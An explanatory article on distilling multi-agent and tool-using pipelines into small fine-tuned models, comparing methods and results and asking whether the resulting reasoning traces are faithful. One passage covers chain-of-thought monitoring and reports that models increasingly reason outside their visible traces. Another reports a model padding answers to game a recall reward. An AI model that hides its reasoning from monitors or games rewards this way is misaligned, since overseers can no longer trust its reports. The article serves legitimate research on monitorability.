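# Distilling the reasoning of agent pipelines into fine-tuned models, and how faithful the resulting traces are

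## What is distilled, and three meanings of a faithful trace

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, using examples the teacher supplies. The usual motive is to save money, since a small language model that imitates a large one well enough on some range of tasks is much cheaper to run. Distillation also lets people copy some of the abilities of a commercial model without seeing its internals, because they need only its output.

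At first that output was mostly answers, but later it included the teacher's reasoning too. The teacher is now often a system of several language models that check each other's work, or one model with a search engine and a code interpreter. The student learns to write reasoning like that system's and then to answer on its own, which often improves its answers. It is harder to determine whether the reasoning it writes is true and, separately, whether that reasoning has much to do with how the student reached its answer.

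### Traces, agents and trajectories

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a problem, it can answer immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, or trace.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It writes a thought, takes an action (such as a search query or a few lines of code) and receives an observation, which is the tool's output. It repeats these steps until it has enough information to answer. Some systems use several agents, with one proposing a solution and another criticising it. The term "pipeline" covers both arrangements. A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, with its thoughts, actions, observations and answer.

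For example, someone asks an agent what $300 invested in a certain share in 2015 would have been worth in 2020. This question is adapted from a figure in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which uses a similar question about Apple stock. The prices here are illustrative and are not those of a real company.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
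|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 2015 price comes first | Search for it | $20 |
| 2 | Now the 2020 price | Search for it | $130 |
| 3 | Work out the number of shares, then their value | Run code: 300 ÷ 20, then × 130 | 15 shares, worth $1,950 |

The agent answers $1,950. The model itself only decides what to look up and what to compute. The search tool supplies both prices, and the interpreter does the arithmetic. A student with no tools that writes out the same solution has to supply the $20 itself, and a small student may well invent it. Kang and colleagues say they want to transfer tool use because small models invent facts and make arithmetic errors.

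### What the student trains on

Most distillation of reasoning uses supervised fine-tuning, which is further training of a model to predict a given target text, token by token. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the target, training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σₙ log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the target after reading everything before it. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the target is true, or to how the teacher came by it.

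Distillation methods differ in their training target. The simplest target is the teacher's answer alone, such as "$1,950". A richer one also includes a chain of thought that the teacher writes before the answer, working alone and from memory. Both are naive distillation, because no pipeline stands behind the text. In pipeline distillation, the reasoning comes from a pipeline's trajectories. The people building the training set may keep the actions and observations, so that the student becomes an agent itself, or rewrite the whole record as one continuous piece of reasoning for a student that will work without tools.

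The choice also affects the loss. When the student will have its own tools, Kang and colleagues exclude the observations from the loss, so the student reads "$20" as context for its next step but isn't trained to produce it. A student without tools has no environment to supply the number, so if the $20 stays in the target text as part of the reasoning, the student learns to produce it too.

A well-known weakness of supervised fine-tuning is that the student learns to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use has to continue its own. An early mistake can leave it with text unlike anything in its training data, which leads to further errors. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores or corrects it token by token. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026)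 describes a standard version, in which the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token based on what the student has written so far, and training reduces the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. So if the student wrongly writes that $300 buys 12 shares at $20, it at least gets some guidance on what to write next.

The way the gap between student and teacher is measured affects what the student learns. A "forward" measure penalises the student for missing continuations that the teacher gives a high probability. A "reverse" measure penalises it for favouring continuations that the teacher gives a low probability, which lets a small student concentrate on the part of the teacher's behaviour it can reproduce. Both measures require the teacher's probabilities, which commercial models often do not expose. Distillation from such a teacher has to use written corrections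 and critiques instead.

### From rationales to whole agents

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early example of training on reasoning. The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The prompt contained a few worked examples, each with an input, a short explanation (a "rationale") and a label, and PaLM then produced rationales and labels for new inputs. The students were T5 models with 220 million to 11 billion parameters.

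Each student learned two tasks, which a prefix on the input told apart: give the label, or give the rationale. The training loss was the sum of the two, with a weight λ on the second:

L = L(label) + λ · L(rationale).

On e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest student trained with rationales needed only an eighth of the unlabelled examples to beat a student trained on PaLM's labels alone for the full set. On ANLI, a harder dataset of the same type, adding rationales improved accuracy over answer-only distillation by an average of 13% across student sizes.

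In this design, the student produces the label and the rationale as separate outputs from the same input. It can print the label with no rationale at all, which Hsieh and colleagues count as an advantage because no large model has to supply a rationale when the student is in use. But this means the rationale plays no part in producing the label. Training on rationales made the student more accurate by shaping its parameters, but a rationale it prints alongside a label may or may not match whatever led to that label. The gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the student reasons the way the rationales describe.

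The DeepSeek-R1 students of early 2025 put the trace and the answer back into a single text, with the trace first. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a large model by reinforcement learning, which means sampling many attempts at a problem and strengthening whatever leads to reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the first version was rewarded for correct final answers in the right format, with no constraint on its reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For the released model, DeepSeek added some example reasoning in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language, and accepted a slight loss of performance.

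DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these students did better than the small models DeepSeek tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys the datasets that other groups soon built, mostly mathematics and code problems with validated R1 traces. This is naive distillation with the teacher's own chain of thought, and it is the natural baseline for judging what a pipeline can add. The teacher's reward on reasoning problems depended on the answers, not on whether each step was right, and DeepSeek had already adjusted the wording of the traces for human readers before the students were trained on them.

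The next move was to distil agents. Kang and colleagues trained students as small as half a billion parameters on the trajectories of a tool-using teacher, and these generally outscored students of the same size that had learned from chains of thought. By September 2026 there was enough work of this kind for Luo and colleagues to survey it and propose a formal description. They write an agent as

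A = (M, R, H).

M is the model or models, including their trained parameters. R is the set of reusable artifacts outside the model, such as memories, stored instructions and scripts. H is the harness, the software that assembles the model's context, calls the tools, and controls when to retry or verify. Under their definition, distillation must lastingly change at least one of the student's three components, so a team of agents that discusses a problem and keeps nothing afterwards does not qualify.

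Their main example is a coding agent that has to repair a program after a library update. The agent replaces an outdated function everywhere, finds that this breaks something else, undoes the change, makes a smaller one and runs all the tests again. The student should learn to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, test widely, and undo changes that break something. This habit could end up in the student's parameters, in a stored script, or in a controller that forces the tests to run.

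Pipeline distillation, in the sense of fine-tuning a single model, puts everything into M. In the teacher, the harness may have ordered the second round of tests. Once only a model remains, its reasoning either omits that step or presents it as the model's own decision ("let me run the tests again"). That sentence reads naturally but misdescribes the original run, in which the harness made the decision.

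### Three ways for a trace to be faithful

Luo and colleagues remark that a rationale's correctness and faithfulness both need attention, alongside its usefulness as a training target. When the teacher is a pipeline, there is a further property to check, which is how well the training text matches the pipeline's log.

*Source fidelity* is whether a training trace records what the teacher or pipeline did. *Step correctness* is whether the statements in a trace are true and follow from one another. *Faithfulness*, in the strict sense, is whether a model's trace reflects the process that produces that model's answer.

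Checking source fidelity requires only the pipeline's log, and checking step correctness in the share example requires only a calculator and a table of past prices. Testing faithfulness instead requires experiments on the student itself, such as deleting a step from its trace or altering a number to see whether the answer changes. These experiments test the student's reliance on the trace. Reliance is only one part of faithfulness, since a trace can influence the answer and still omit something else that influenced it, such as a hint in the question.

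A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two. We can see this by supposing that the same text is first a training example and later the student's output for the same question.

Suppose the agent had skipped the interpreter in step 3, wrongly calculated that $300 buys 12 shares at $20, and answered $1,560. A training trace that reports all this has perfect source fidelity but contains a false step. If the student has only memorised $1,560 as the answer to this question, and would give it even with the working deleted, its trace is also unfaithful. Kang and colleagues discard trajectories with wrong answers, so their filter would remove this one but keep a run in which two errors cancelled out.

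Suppose instead that the agent found $1,950 on a web page and copied it. To tidy the training data, someone has another model write a solution showing that $300 buys 15 shares at $20 each, and that 15 times $130 is $1,950. Every step is correct, but the agent took none of them. If a student model then recalls $1,950 and prints this derivation before the answer, its trace has correct steps but no source fidelity or faithfulness.

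A trace can be faithful even if it is incorrect and contradicts the agent's log. Suppose the rewriting model miscopies the 2015 price as $30 and uses it to get 10 shares and then $1,300. A student trained on this and many other examples may have learned to compute from whatever price is in its trace, so its $1,300 really does come from the $30. In that case, if the $30 were changed to $20 and the student continued from there, it would get $1,950. This trace would be more useful for finding out why the student went wrong than the flawless derivation in the previous case.

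These properties can also conflict. "I searched and found a price of $20" may accurately record the agent's run, but it is false when a student with no search tool says it. Training text that is accurate about the agent's run can therefore teach a student to misreport its own, and a rewriter who removes the search to avoid this makes the text a less accurate record of what the agent did. A verbatim log reliably shows which searches the agent made and what they returned, but the thoughts in it were also generated by a model. Whether those thoughts were faithful is an open question, which also applies to the traces of a student trained on them.

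This matters to people who oversee models by reading their traces or having another model read them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described such reading as a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile safety method, and the worry about fragility looks justified. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is now typical for one frontier model to review another's actions and written reasoning, and that several of the properties that make this work are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one of the measurements, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),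 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this has less need of its trace, and a reader has less reason to assume that the work happened there. Distillation may add to the difficulty, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, and every distilled student trains on such data.

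## Distilling debates and teams of agents into one model

A debate between copies of one model is about the simplest pipeline to distil, because it needs no tools. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of distilling debates into a range of smaller student models. They mainly wanted to reduce the computation needed to answer each question. Five agents that debate for three rounds write up to fifteen solutions per question, while the student writes one.

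### From a debate to training data

In AgentArk, five copies of the teacher first solve a problem independently. In the next round each copy reads the other four solutions and can revise its own. The debate stops when the copies agree or after three rounds, and a sixth agent summarises the final answer. The main teacher was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba. The training questions came from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and MetaMathQA) and from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions styled after medical exams.

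Another model then compares each agent's final answer with the answer in the dataset and rejects the wrong ones. Because it doesn't check the reasoning, it lets through right answers reached by faulty steps, as Kang and colleagues' filter does. Luo, Jin and colleagues give priority to "corrective" traces, in which an agent started with a mistake and fixed it after reading the others' criticism. They hope a student will learn from these to catch its own mistakes.

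It is unclear how much this filter removed. The published totals are about 342,000 questions and 2 million traces, with six traces per question in every dataset. The counts are also identical for all three teachers. A filter that rejects wrong answers should leave uneven counts, with fewer traces from the weakest teacher, so the published totals may count everything the debates produced before filtering.

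### Three ways to train the student

*Reasoning-enhanced fine-tuning* is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a debater's trace followed by the answer:

L = −[ Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) + log p(y* | x, r) ].

Here x is the problem, r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the trace r, and y* is the correct answer. The sum trains the student to write the trace, and the last term trains it to give the answer given the problem and the trace. The answer can depend on the trace but doesn't have to, because a student that can already guess y* from x alone reduces the last term just as well.

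*Data augmentation* uses several traces per problem. A large model reads the raw debate and extracts one to three correct traces that differ in method, for example in how they break the problem up. Luo, Jin and colleagues drop any problem that fewer than two agents solved. The loss is

L = −(1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, rᵢ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where k is the number of traces, rᵢ is one of them, and y₁, y₂, … are the target tokens. Dividing by k stops a problem with three traces from counting three times as much as a problem with one. (Taken literally, this formula trains only the text that follows each trace, but the accompanying description makes it clear that the student should learn the traces too.)

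*Process-aware distillation* is more complicated and uses reinforcement learning. It starts by training a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This model begins as a copy of the student. Training at first adjusts only its last layer and the part that outputs the score, and later the whole model. The loss compares a favoured step with steps from other agents' traces:

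L = −Σₜ log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ].

The favoured step's score is s⁺ and its rivals' scores are s⁻, all between 0 and 1. The loss falls as s⁺ rises relative to s⁻, and a smaller τ makes it more sensitive to small differences between scores. Steps more consistent with the consensus of the debate should score higher, so the reward model learns what the group tended to agree on, which is often but not always true.

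The student then trains against this reward model with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). It writes a group of G solutions to the same problem, and the reward model gives each one a total score Rᵢ. The advantage of a solution is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose four solutions score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the best solution more likely and the worst one less likely, while the two average ones don't directly affect the update. If the scores were 0.09, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03, the advantages would be the same, so training would still make the best of four bad solutions more likely.

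The full objective, which training tries to increase, is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL.

The ratio ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the current student divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing this ratio. With ε = 0.2, if the best solution above has become 1.5 times as likely, its term is 1.2 × 1.41 = 1.70 instead of 1.5 × 1.41 = 2.12, and making the solution even more likely doesn't increase the term. KL measures how far the student has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

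### What the students gained

Luo, Jin and colleagues report that, across 120 experiments, the student models improved on a single agent by an average of 4.8%, slightly less than the full debate did. The gains were larger on familiar tasks (4–6% on average, 30% at most) than on unfamiliar ones (1–3% on average, 7% at most).

These percentages appear to be relative. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the scores in the paper's appendix work out to an average relative gain of 4.8% for process-aware distillation, which matches the headline figure. In accuracy points the gain is about 2.5, and nearly half of that comes from one student, Google's older Gemma-7B, on one test, GSM8K. Without that result, the average gain is 1.4 points.

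The following table gives GSM8K accuracy for each student, averaged over the four training sets, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

| Student | Untrained | Reasoning fine-tuning | Data augmentation | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 70.1 |
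| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 41.1 | 46.1 | 42.6 |

Plain fine-tuning on debate traces made three of the five students worse. For Qwen3-8B it lowered the GSM8K score with every teacher and every training set. Process-aware distillation was the only method in these tests that never scored below the untrained model, though data augmentation beat it for three students. It also takes much more compute, about 160 GPU-hours for an 8B student, compared with 6 for plain fine-tuning and 8 for data augmentation.

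The results have no error bars because repeating the runs would have cost too much. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so one percentage point is about 13 problems, and many differences in the table are around that size.

Within the Qwen family, the two smaller students gained more than the 8B one. But when the debate grew from 5 agents to 10 and then 20, Qwen3-8B improved by a small and shrinking amount each time, while Qwen3-0.6B gained nothing and sometimes got worse. Luo, Jin and colleagues think the smallest student lacks the capacity to absorb longer and more varied traces, which seems plausible. They also conclude that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the student, but their own figures hardly support this. Replacing a 0.6B reward model with an 8B one changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 points for both student sizes they tried.

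Luo, Jin and colleagues argue that students need to see reasoning, based on a pilot experiment that trained students only on the answers in the datasets. The GSM8K results support this: training on GSM8K answers made four of the five students worse, including Qwen3-8B, which fell from 88.2 to 81.4. On MedMCQA, however, three of the five students did better with answers alone than with debate traces. Gemma-7B scored 57.1 with answers alone and at most 51.4 with debate traces. The advantage was more than 3 points for Qwen3-0.6B and about 1 point for Qwen3-1.7B, while the other two students scored about the same either way. Medical exam questions depend heavily on recalling facts, so debate reasoning may help little with them.

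### What the "reasoning quality" scores measure

Luo, Jin and colleagues also had another language model, InternLM-2.5-20b-chat, grade the students' reasoning. Process-aware distillation raised the score for checking intermediate steps from 2.41 to 4.07 and for coherence from 1.88 to 3.96. They write that this method scored highest on every measure, but their table shows that data augmentation scored higher on breaking problems into steps and on locating errors.

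These grades describe how the reasoning reads to another model. A trace can score well for checking its work because it contains sentences about checking. In the paper's example, a distilled student correctly works out that Cindy has 27 eggs, but its apparent check only copies the whole calculation again before it writes that its reasoning is correct and consistent with the problem. The grader did not delete or alter steps to see whether the answer changed, so the scores are not evidence of faithfulness.

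The other measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a given text better. Distillation lowered the students' perplexity on reference solutions from 1.92 to between 1.56 and 1.80. Fine-tuning on similar solutions would probably lower perplexity whether or not it improved the students' reasoning.

### Teams with different roles

The agents in a debate all do the same job, but in many other pipelines each agent has its own role, and the student model has to learn to perform all of them in turn.

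In *MaskSearch*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) used a team of three agents to answer questions with a search engine. A planner breaks the question into parts and proposes a first query. A rewriter improves the query and runs the search. An observer reads the results and decides whether the team can answer or needs another search. Qwen-Max, a large Alibaba model, played all three roles. Wu and colleagues kept 58,000 traces with correct answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

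A 1.5B student prompted to play the three roles averaged 47.6 on six question-answering datasets. Fine-tuning on the 58,000 traces raised this to 59.2, and a 7B student's average from 58.3 to 67.3. However, the traces came from a much stronger model, so these gains combine the effects of the team and a better teacher. Reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, without teacher traces, brought the same students to 57.2 and 67.7.

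The scores measure recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, and when Wu and colleagues tried it as a training reward, the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant text.

Their larger experiment added a stage before the HotpotQA training. They hid names, dates and other key terms in Wikipedia paragraphs and had the student search for the missing words. The team of agents wrote the first 250,000 traces. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7B model on these to write the next batch, and updated the model at 500,000 and 1 million traces. Most of the final 10 million traces therefore came from a single model that had learned to imitate the team. With this extra stage, the 1.5B student reached 65.3 and the 7B student 69.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger students gained less because the self-generated data lacked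 variety.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) distilled a larger team in *Chain-of-Agents*. Their teacher was OAgents, an open-source system, and their format has roles for thinking, planning, reflecting and verifying, as well as agents that search, read web pages and run code. They recorded which agent acted, the information it had at the time and what it produced, then wrote the sequence as one text with a tag for each role. The student still uses tools, and the training loss excludes the tools' output.

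Four filters reduced the question-answering and web data to 16,433 trajectories:

1. Remove runs with fewer than five interactions.
2. Remove runs with wrong answers, redundant tool calls or ignored instructions.
3. Keep fewer of the runs that contain no reflection.
4. Repeat the runs in which a checking agent gave a low score at first and the team went on to find the right answer.

The last two filters reduce source fidelity across the dataset, even if each trajectory accurately records its run, because self-correction is more common in the filtered traces than in the team's runs overall. A student trained on these traces learns to reflect and correct itself more often than its teacher.

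On GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions, a 32B student with fine-tuning alone scored 50.5%. Three other web agents fine-tuned from the same base model scored between 35.0% and 46.6%, but the test had only 103 questions, so the student beat the best of them by four questions. Reinforcement learning then raised the student's score to 55.3%, against 58.3% for OAgents running on GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Li and colleagues also report using 84.6% fewer tokens than a traditional multi-agent system. This is an impressive reduction for a small loss of accuracy, but it is partly due to reinforcement learning. On simpler question-answering tests, their fine-tuned student with a 7B base model averaged 43.0, while Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning and no team of agents, averaged 43.1.

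### Verifying and refining

In some "multi-agent" datasets, the models that solve the problems don't talk to each other. For *ReasonMed*, Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025) had three models of about 70 billion parameters each answer 195,000 medical questions three times, at different levels of randomness, which produced about 1.75 million reasoning paths. A verifier with access to the correct answer then checked each path's conclusion, logic and medical facts, and recorded the errors in the paths that failed.

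The next step depended on how many of a question's nine paths passed:

| Paths that passed | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | A ranking model chose the best two |
| 2 to 4 | A ranking model chose two, and GPT-4o-mini revised them using the verifier's notes on the failures |
| 0 or 1 | OpenAI's o1 wrote new reasoning |

About 370,000 examples remained. A revised trace no longer records what any one model did, because it includes corrections to mistakes that other models made. The refining prompt also contains the correct answer. GPT-4o rated a sample of traces 7.37 out of 10 before revision and 8.17 after it, but GPT-4o-mini, a closely related model, wrote the revisions.

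Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7B student on three versions of the data. It scored 69.1% on medical questions when trained on the full reasoning, 67.0% on short summaries of it, and 69.6% on both together. The best earlier model of similar size scored 65.5%, but its training data was different.

Using three teachers may have mattered less than the number of attempts and the filtering. The strongest teacher was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and only 1.8% of all questions were ones that it failed and both others answered correctly. A dataset built from nine attempts by that model alone would have been a useful comparison.

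### What the comparisons hold fixed

To show that a team is a better teacher than a lone model, an experiment should give both the same amount of computation, filter their traces the same way, and train the students on the same number of tokens. None of these four papers does this.

| Comparison | Teacher compute | Filtering | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentArk: debate traces or dataset answers | Different; answers need no teacher | Different | Different; traces are much longer |
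| AgentArk: the three training methods | Same debates, plus extra models for two methods | Different | Different |
| MaskSearch: team traces or reinforcement learning | Different; reinforcement learning needs no teacher traces | Different | Different |
| Chain-of-Agents or other web agents | Different | Different | Different |
| ReasonMed: full reasoning or summaries | Same, plus a summariser | Same | Different |
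| ReasonMed or earlier medical models | Different | Different | Different |

Training length affects the ReasonMed comparison. Three passes through the summaries took about nine hours. One pass through the full reasoning probably took about eight, and the student scored 67.8% after that pass. At roughly equal training time, the advantage of full reasoning shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8.

The obvious missing baseline is distillation from the teacher's own chain of thought, in which a model such as Qwen3-32B answers each question alone as many times as the debaters did. AgentArk comes closest in a side experiment that replaces debate with self-consistency, where a model answers several times independently and takes the most common answer. For a Qwen3-8B student trained and tested on GSM8K, this change raised the score by about 1.5 points with plain fine-tuning and with data augmentation, and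 lowered it by about half a point with process-aware distillation. These single runs with one student cannot settle the question, but they give little reason to think that debate helps beyond providing several attempts to choose from.

### When a team's skill does not transfer

The most tightly controlled evidence comes from a study that involved no fine-tuning. In *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) converted published workflows for four kinds of data-science task into "skills", meaning tools and written instructions that a single agent uses at run time. They made two versions of each skill with the same tools and background knowledge, but only one included the workflow's guidance on what to do and in what order.

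One task was to estimate a causal effect from data. On a set of textbook problems, the guidance helped the agent choose the right statistical method but made its numerical estimates worse. Xu and colleagues measure a skill by the share of the unaided agent's error that it removes. Adding the guidance raised that share by 19.6 points for choosing the method and lowered it by 10.3 points for the estimate. The original workflow also chose the right method more often than an agent with no skill (83% of the time, against 62%), but its estimates were off by 54% on average, against 31%.

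Xu and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call behavior-outcome freedom. They run the unaided agent several times on the same question and, for each pair of runs, measure how differently the agent behaved (U) and how far apart the two scores were (V). Then

F = 1 − ρ(U, V),

where ρ is the rank correlation. If F is near 0, runs that behave differently also score differently, so steering the agent towards a good approach pays off. If F is near 1, behaviour gives little indication of the score, and strict guidance mostly rules out approaches that might have worked just as well. For the causal task, F was 0.10 when the score was the choice of method and 1.03 when it was the numerical error. Over 16 matched comparisons, the benefit of the guidance fell as F rose, with a correlation of −0.80.

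Learning a workflow's procedure along with its knowledge may hurt students like Qwen3-8B, which got worse at GSM8K after learning from debates. A prompt can include the knowledge without the procedure, but a trace mixes the two, so a student fine-tuned on it learns both. A model that already solves 88% of the problems its own way may gain little from a different procedure. AgentArk did not test this explanation.

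Xu and colleagues also used F to decide when to keep the guidance, with a cut-off they had set on other kinds of task. On average this removed 31% of the unaided agent's error, compared with about 22% for either always keeping or always dropping the guidance. Measuring F for the causal task cost $6.12, which is cheap enough to try before fine-tuning on a team's traces. So far, though, the evidence that F predicts anything comes from instructions in a prompt.

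## Distilling tool-using agents

A student model that still uses tools can be trained on the teacher's trajectory almost unchanged. Most such agents use the ReAct format, in which the model pauses after writing each action so the harness can run it and add the observation to the context. Joining the question, thoughts, actions and observations in order gives a single text for fine-tuning.

The usual loss, which leaves out the observations, is

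L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where mᵢ is 1 for tokens in thoughts and actions and 0 for tokens in observations. These zeros are the "mask", and the student only reads the tokens they cover. In the share example, the sequence divides up like this:

| Part of the sequence | Learned | Only read |
|---|---|---|
| Question | | What $300 invested in 2015 was worth in 2020 |
| Step 1 | "The 2015 price comes first"; the search | $20 |
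| Step 2 | "Now the 2020 price"; the search | $130 |
| Step 3 | "Work out the number of shares, then their value"; the code 300 ÷ 20, then × 130 | 15 shares, worth $1,950 |
| Answer | $1,950 | |

The number 20 appears twice, first in a search result the student only reads and then in the code it learns to write in step 3. By then the $20 is already in the context, so copying it is the easiest way to predict the number. The student practises using what the search returned and doesn't need to memorise the price to lower the loss.

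For example, suppose the first search query and the "$20" are one token each, and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. The query then adds 0.69 to the loss. The "$20" would add 4.61, but the mask removes it.

### Training on the observations too

Most people who fine-tune agents use this mask, though few have tested whether it helps. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed it. Their method, ActObs, uses the loss

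L = −( Σ log p(action tokens) + λ Σ log p(observation tokens) ) / ( A + λO ),

where "action tokens" include the thoughts, and A and O are the numbers of tokens of each kind. Setting λ to 0 restores the mask, and setting it to 1, their default, treats all these tokens alike. In the two-token example, the loss goes from 0.69 to (0.69 + 4.61)/2 = 2.65, and most of it now comes from the share price.

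Zhang and colleagues trained command-line agents, whose observations are terminal output. This output often follows from the command, so a student that can predict it has learned something about what its actions do, for example that deleting a folder will make the next command fail. Memorising an observation such as a share price is not much use.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens in these trajectories. They then applied reinforcement learning, again with GRPO, rewarding the students only for completing tasks. The table gives success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The last two columns count a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

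| Student and stage | One attempt, masked | One attempt, ActObs | 16 attempts, masked | 16 attempts, ActObs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fine-tuned | 4.5 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 9.2 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

Fine-tuning on observations made little difference at first and slightly hurt the 8B student. The benefit appeared after reinforcement learning, mostly on single attempts for the 4B student and on repeated attempts for the 8B student. At 16 attempts, the difference was one task out of 89 for the 4B student and three for the 8B student, and the published error bars cover repeated attempts but not repeated training runs. The evidence is somewhat better on a set of 225 code-editing tasks unlike anything in the training data, where ActObs raised the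 4B student's final single-attempt score from 9.7% to 13.9% and the 8B student's from 12.7% to 14.2%.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing how the two kinds of token would change the model's parameters. The directions of change were similar at the start of training, with a cosine of 0.83, but the similarity vanished within 20 steps, so learning actions no longer helped the student predict observations. By the end of training, the masked students predicted terminal output worse than the original models did. The ActObs students also kept more variety in details such as file paths and command options, which left reinforcement learning more to explore. Learning observations first and actions afterwards did not give the same benefit at 16 attempts, so learning both together seems to matter.

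Anyone who plans to stop after fine-tuning has little reason to remove the mask. The result also may not carry over to search agents, whose observations are much harder to predict from the query.

### Small agents and larger chain-of-thought students

Kang and colleagues compared pipeline distillation with naive distillation fairly directly, because their agent and chain-of-thought students learned from the same teacher and the same questions. The teacher was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the students had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each agent action was a short Python program that could do arithmetic or search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The teacher tried 1,000 HotpotQA questions and 2,000 MATH problems, once as an agent and once with chain-of-thought reasoning. The students trained on the roughly 2,000 trajectories that had correct answers.

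Kang and colleagues made two additions to plain agent distillation. The first is the *first-thought prefix*. On hard MATH problems, the teacher solved 71.1% with a chain of thought but only 58.4% as an agent. Its chains of thought tended to open with a plan, whereas as an agent it often went straight to a calculation. They therefore had the agent continue from the first step of the teacher's chain of thought, which raised its score to 67.1%. The student learns to open this way itself, so it doesn't need a prefix when in use.

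The other addition, *self-consistent action generation*, applies when the student is in use. At each step, the student writes eight versions of its thought and action. The system runs the code, discards any version that fails, and keeps one that produced the most common output. In step 3 of the share example, if two versions crashed, one printed $1,560 and five printed $1,950, the system would keep one of the five. The resulting trajectory includes only the selected thought and action for each step and doesn't record the vote.

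The students were tested on four sets of factual questions that require several pieces of information, and four sets of mathematics problems. Only two of the eight sets came from the same sources as the training questions. The table gives average scores.

| Student | Chain-of-thought distillation | The same, with retrieved documents | Agent distillation | Agent with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
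| 0.5B | 13.6 | 15.9 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 21.2 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 27.7 | 28.5 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 33.5 | 32.1 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that agents match or beat chain-of-thought models two to four times their size. The 0.5B agent matches the 1.5B chain-of-thought student, the 1.5B agent beats the 3B student, and the 3B agent beats the 7B student. The 7B agent also beats the 32B teacher when the teacher uses chain of thought (39.5), but not when it works as an agent (46.0).

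The claim is weakest for the smallest agent. Without the eight samples per step, it scores 19.9, below the 1.5B chain-of-thought student, and even with them it trails a 1.5B student that has retrieved documents. The other comparisons still hold when the agent loses the extra samples or the student is given retrieved documents.

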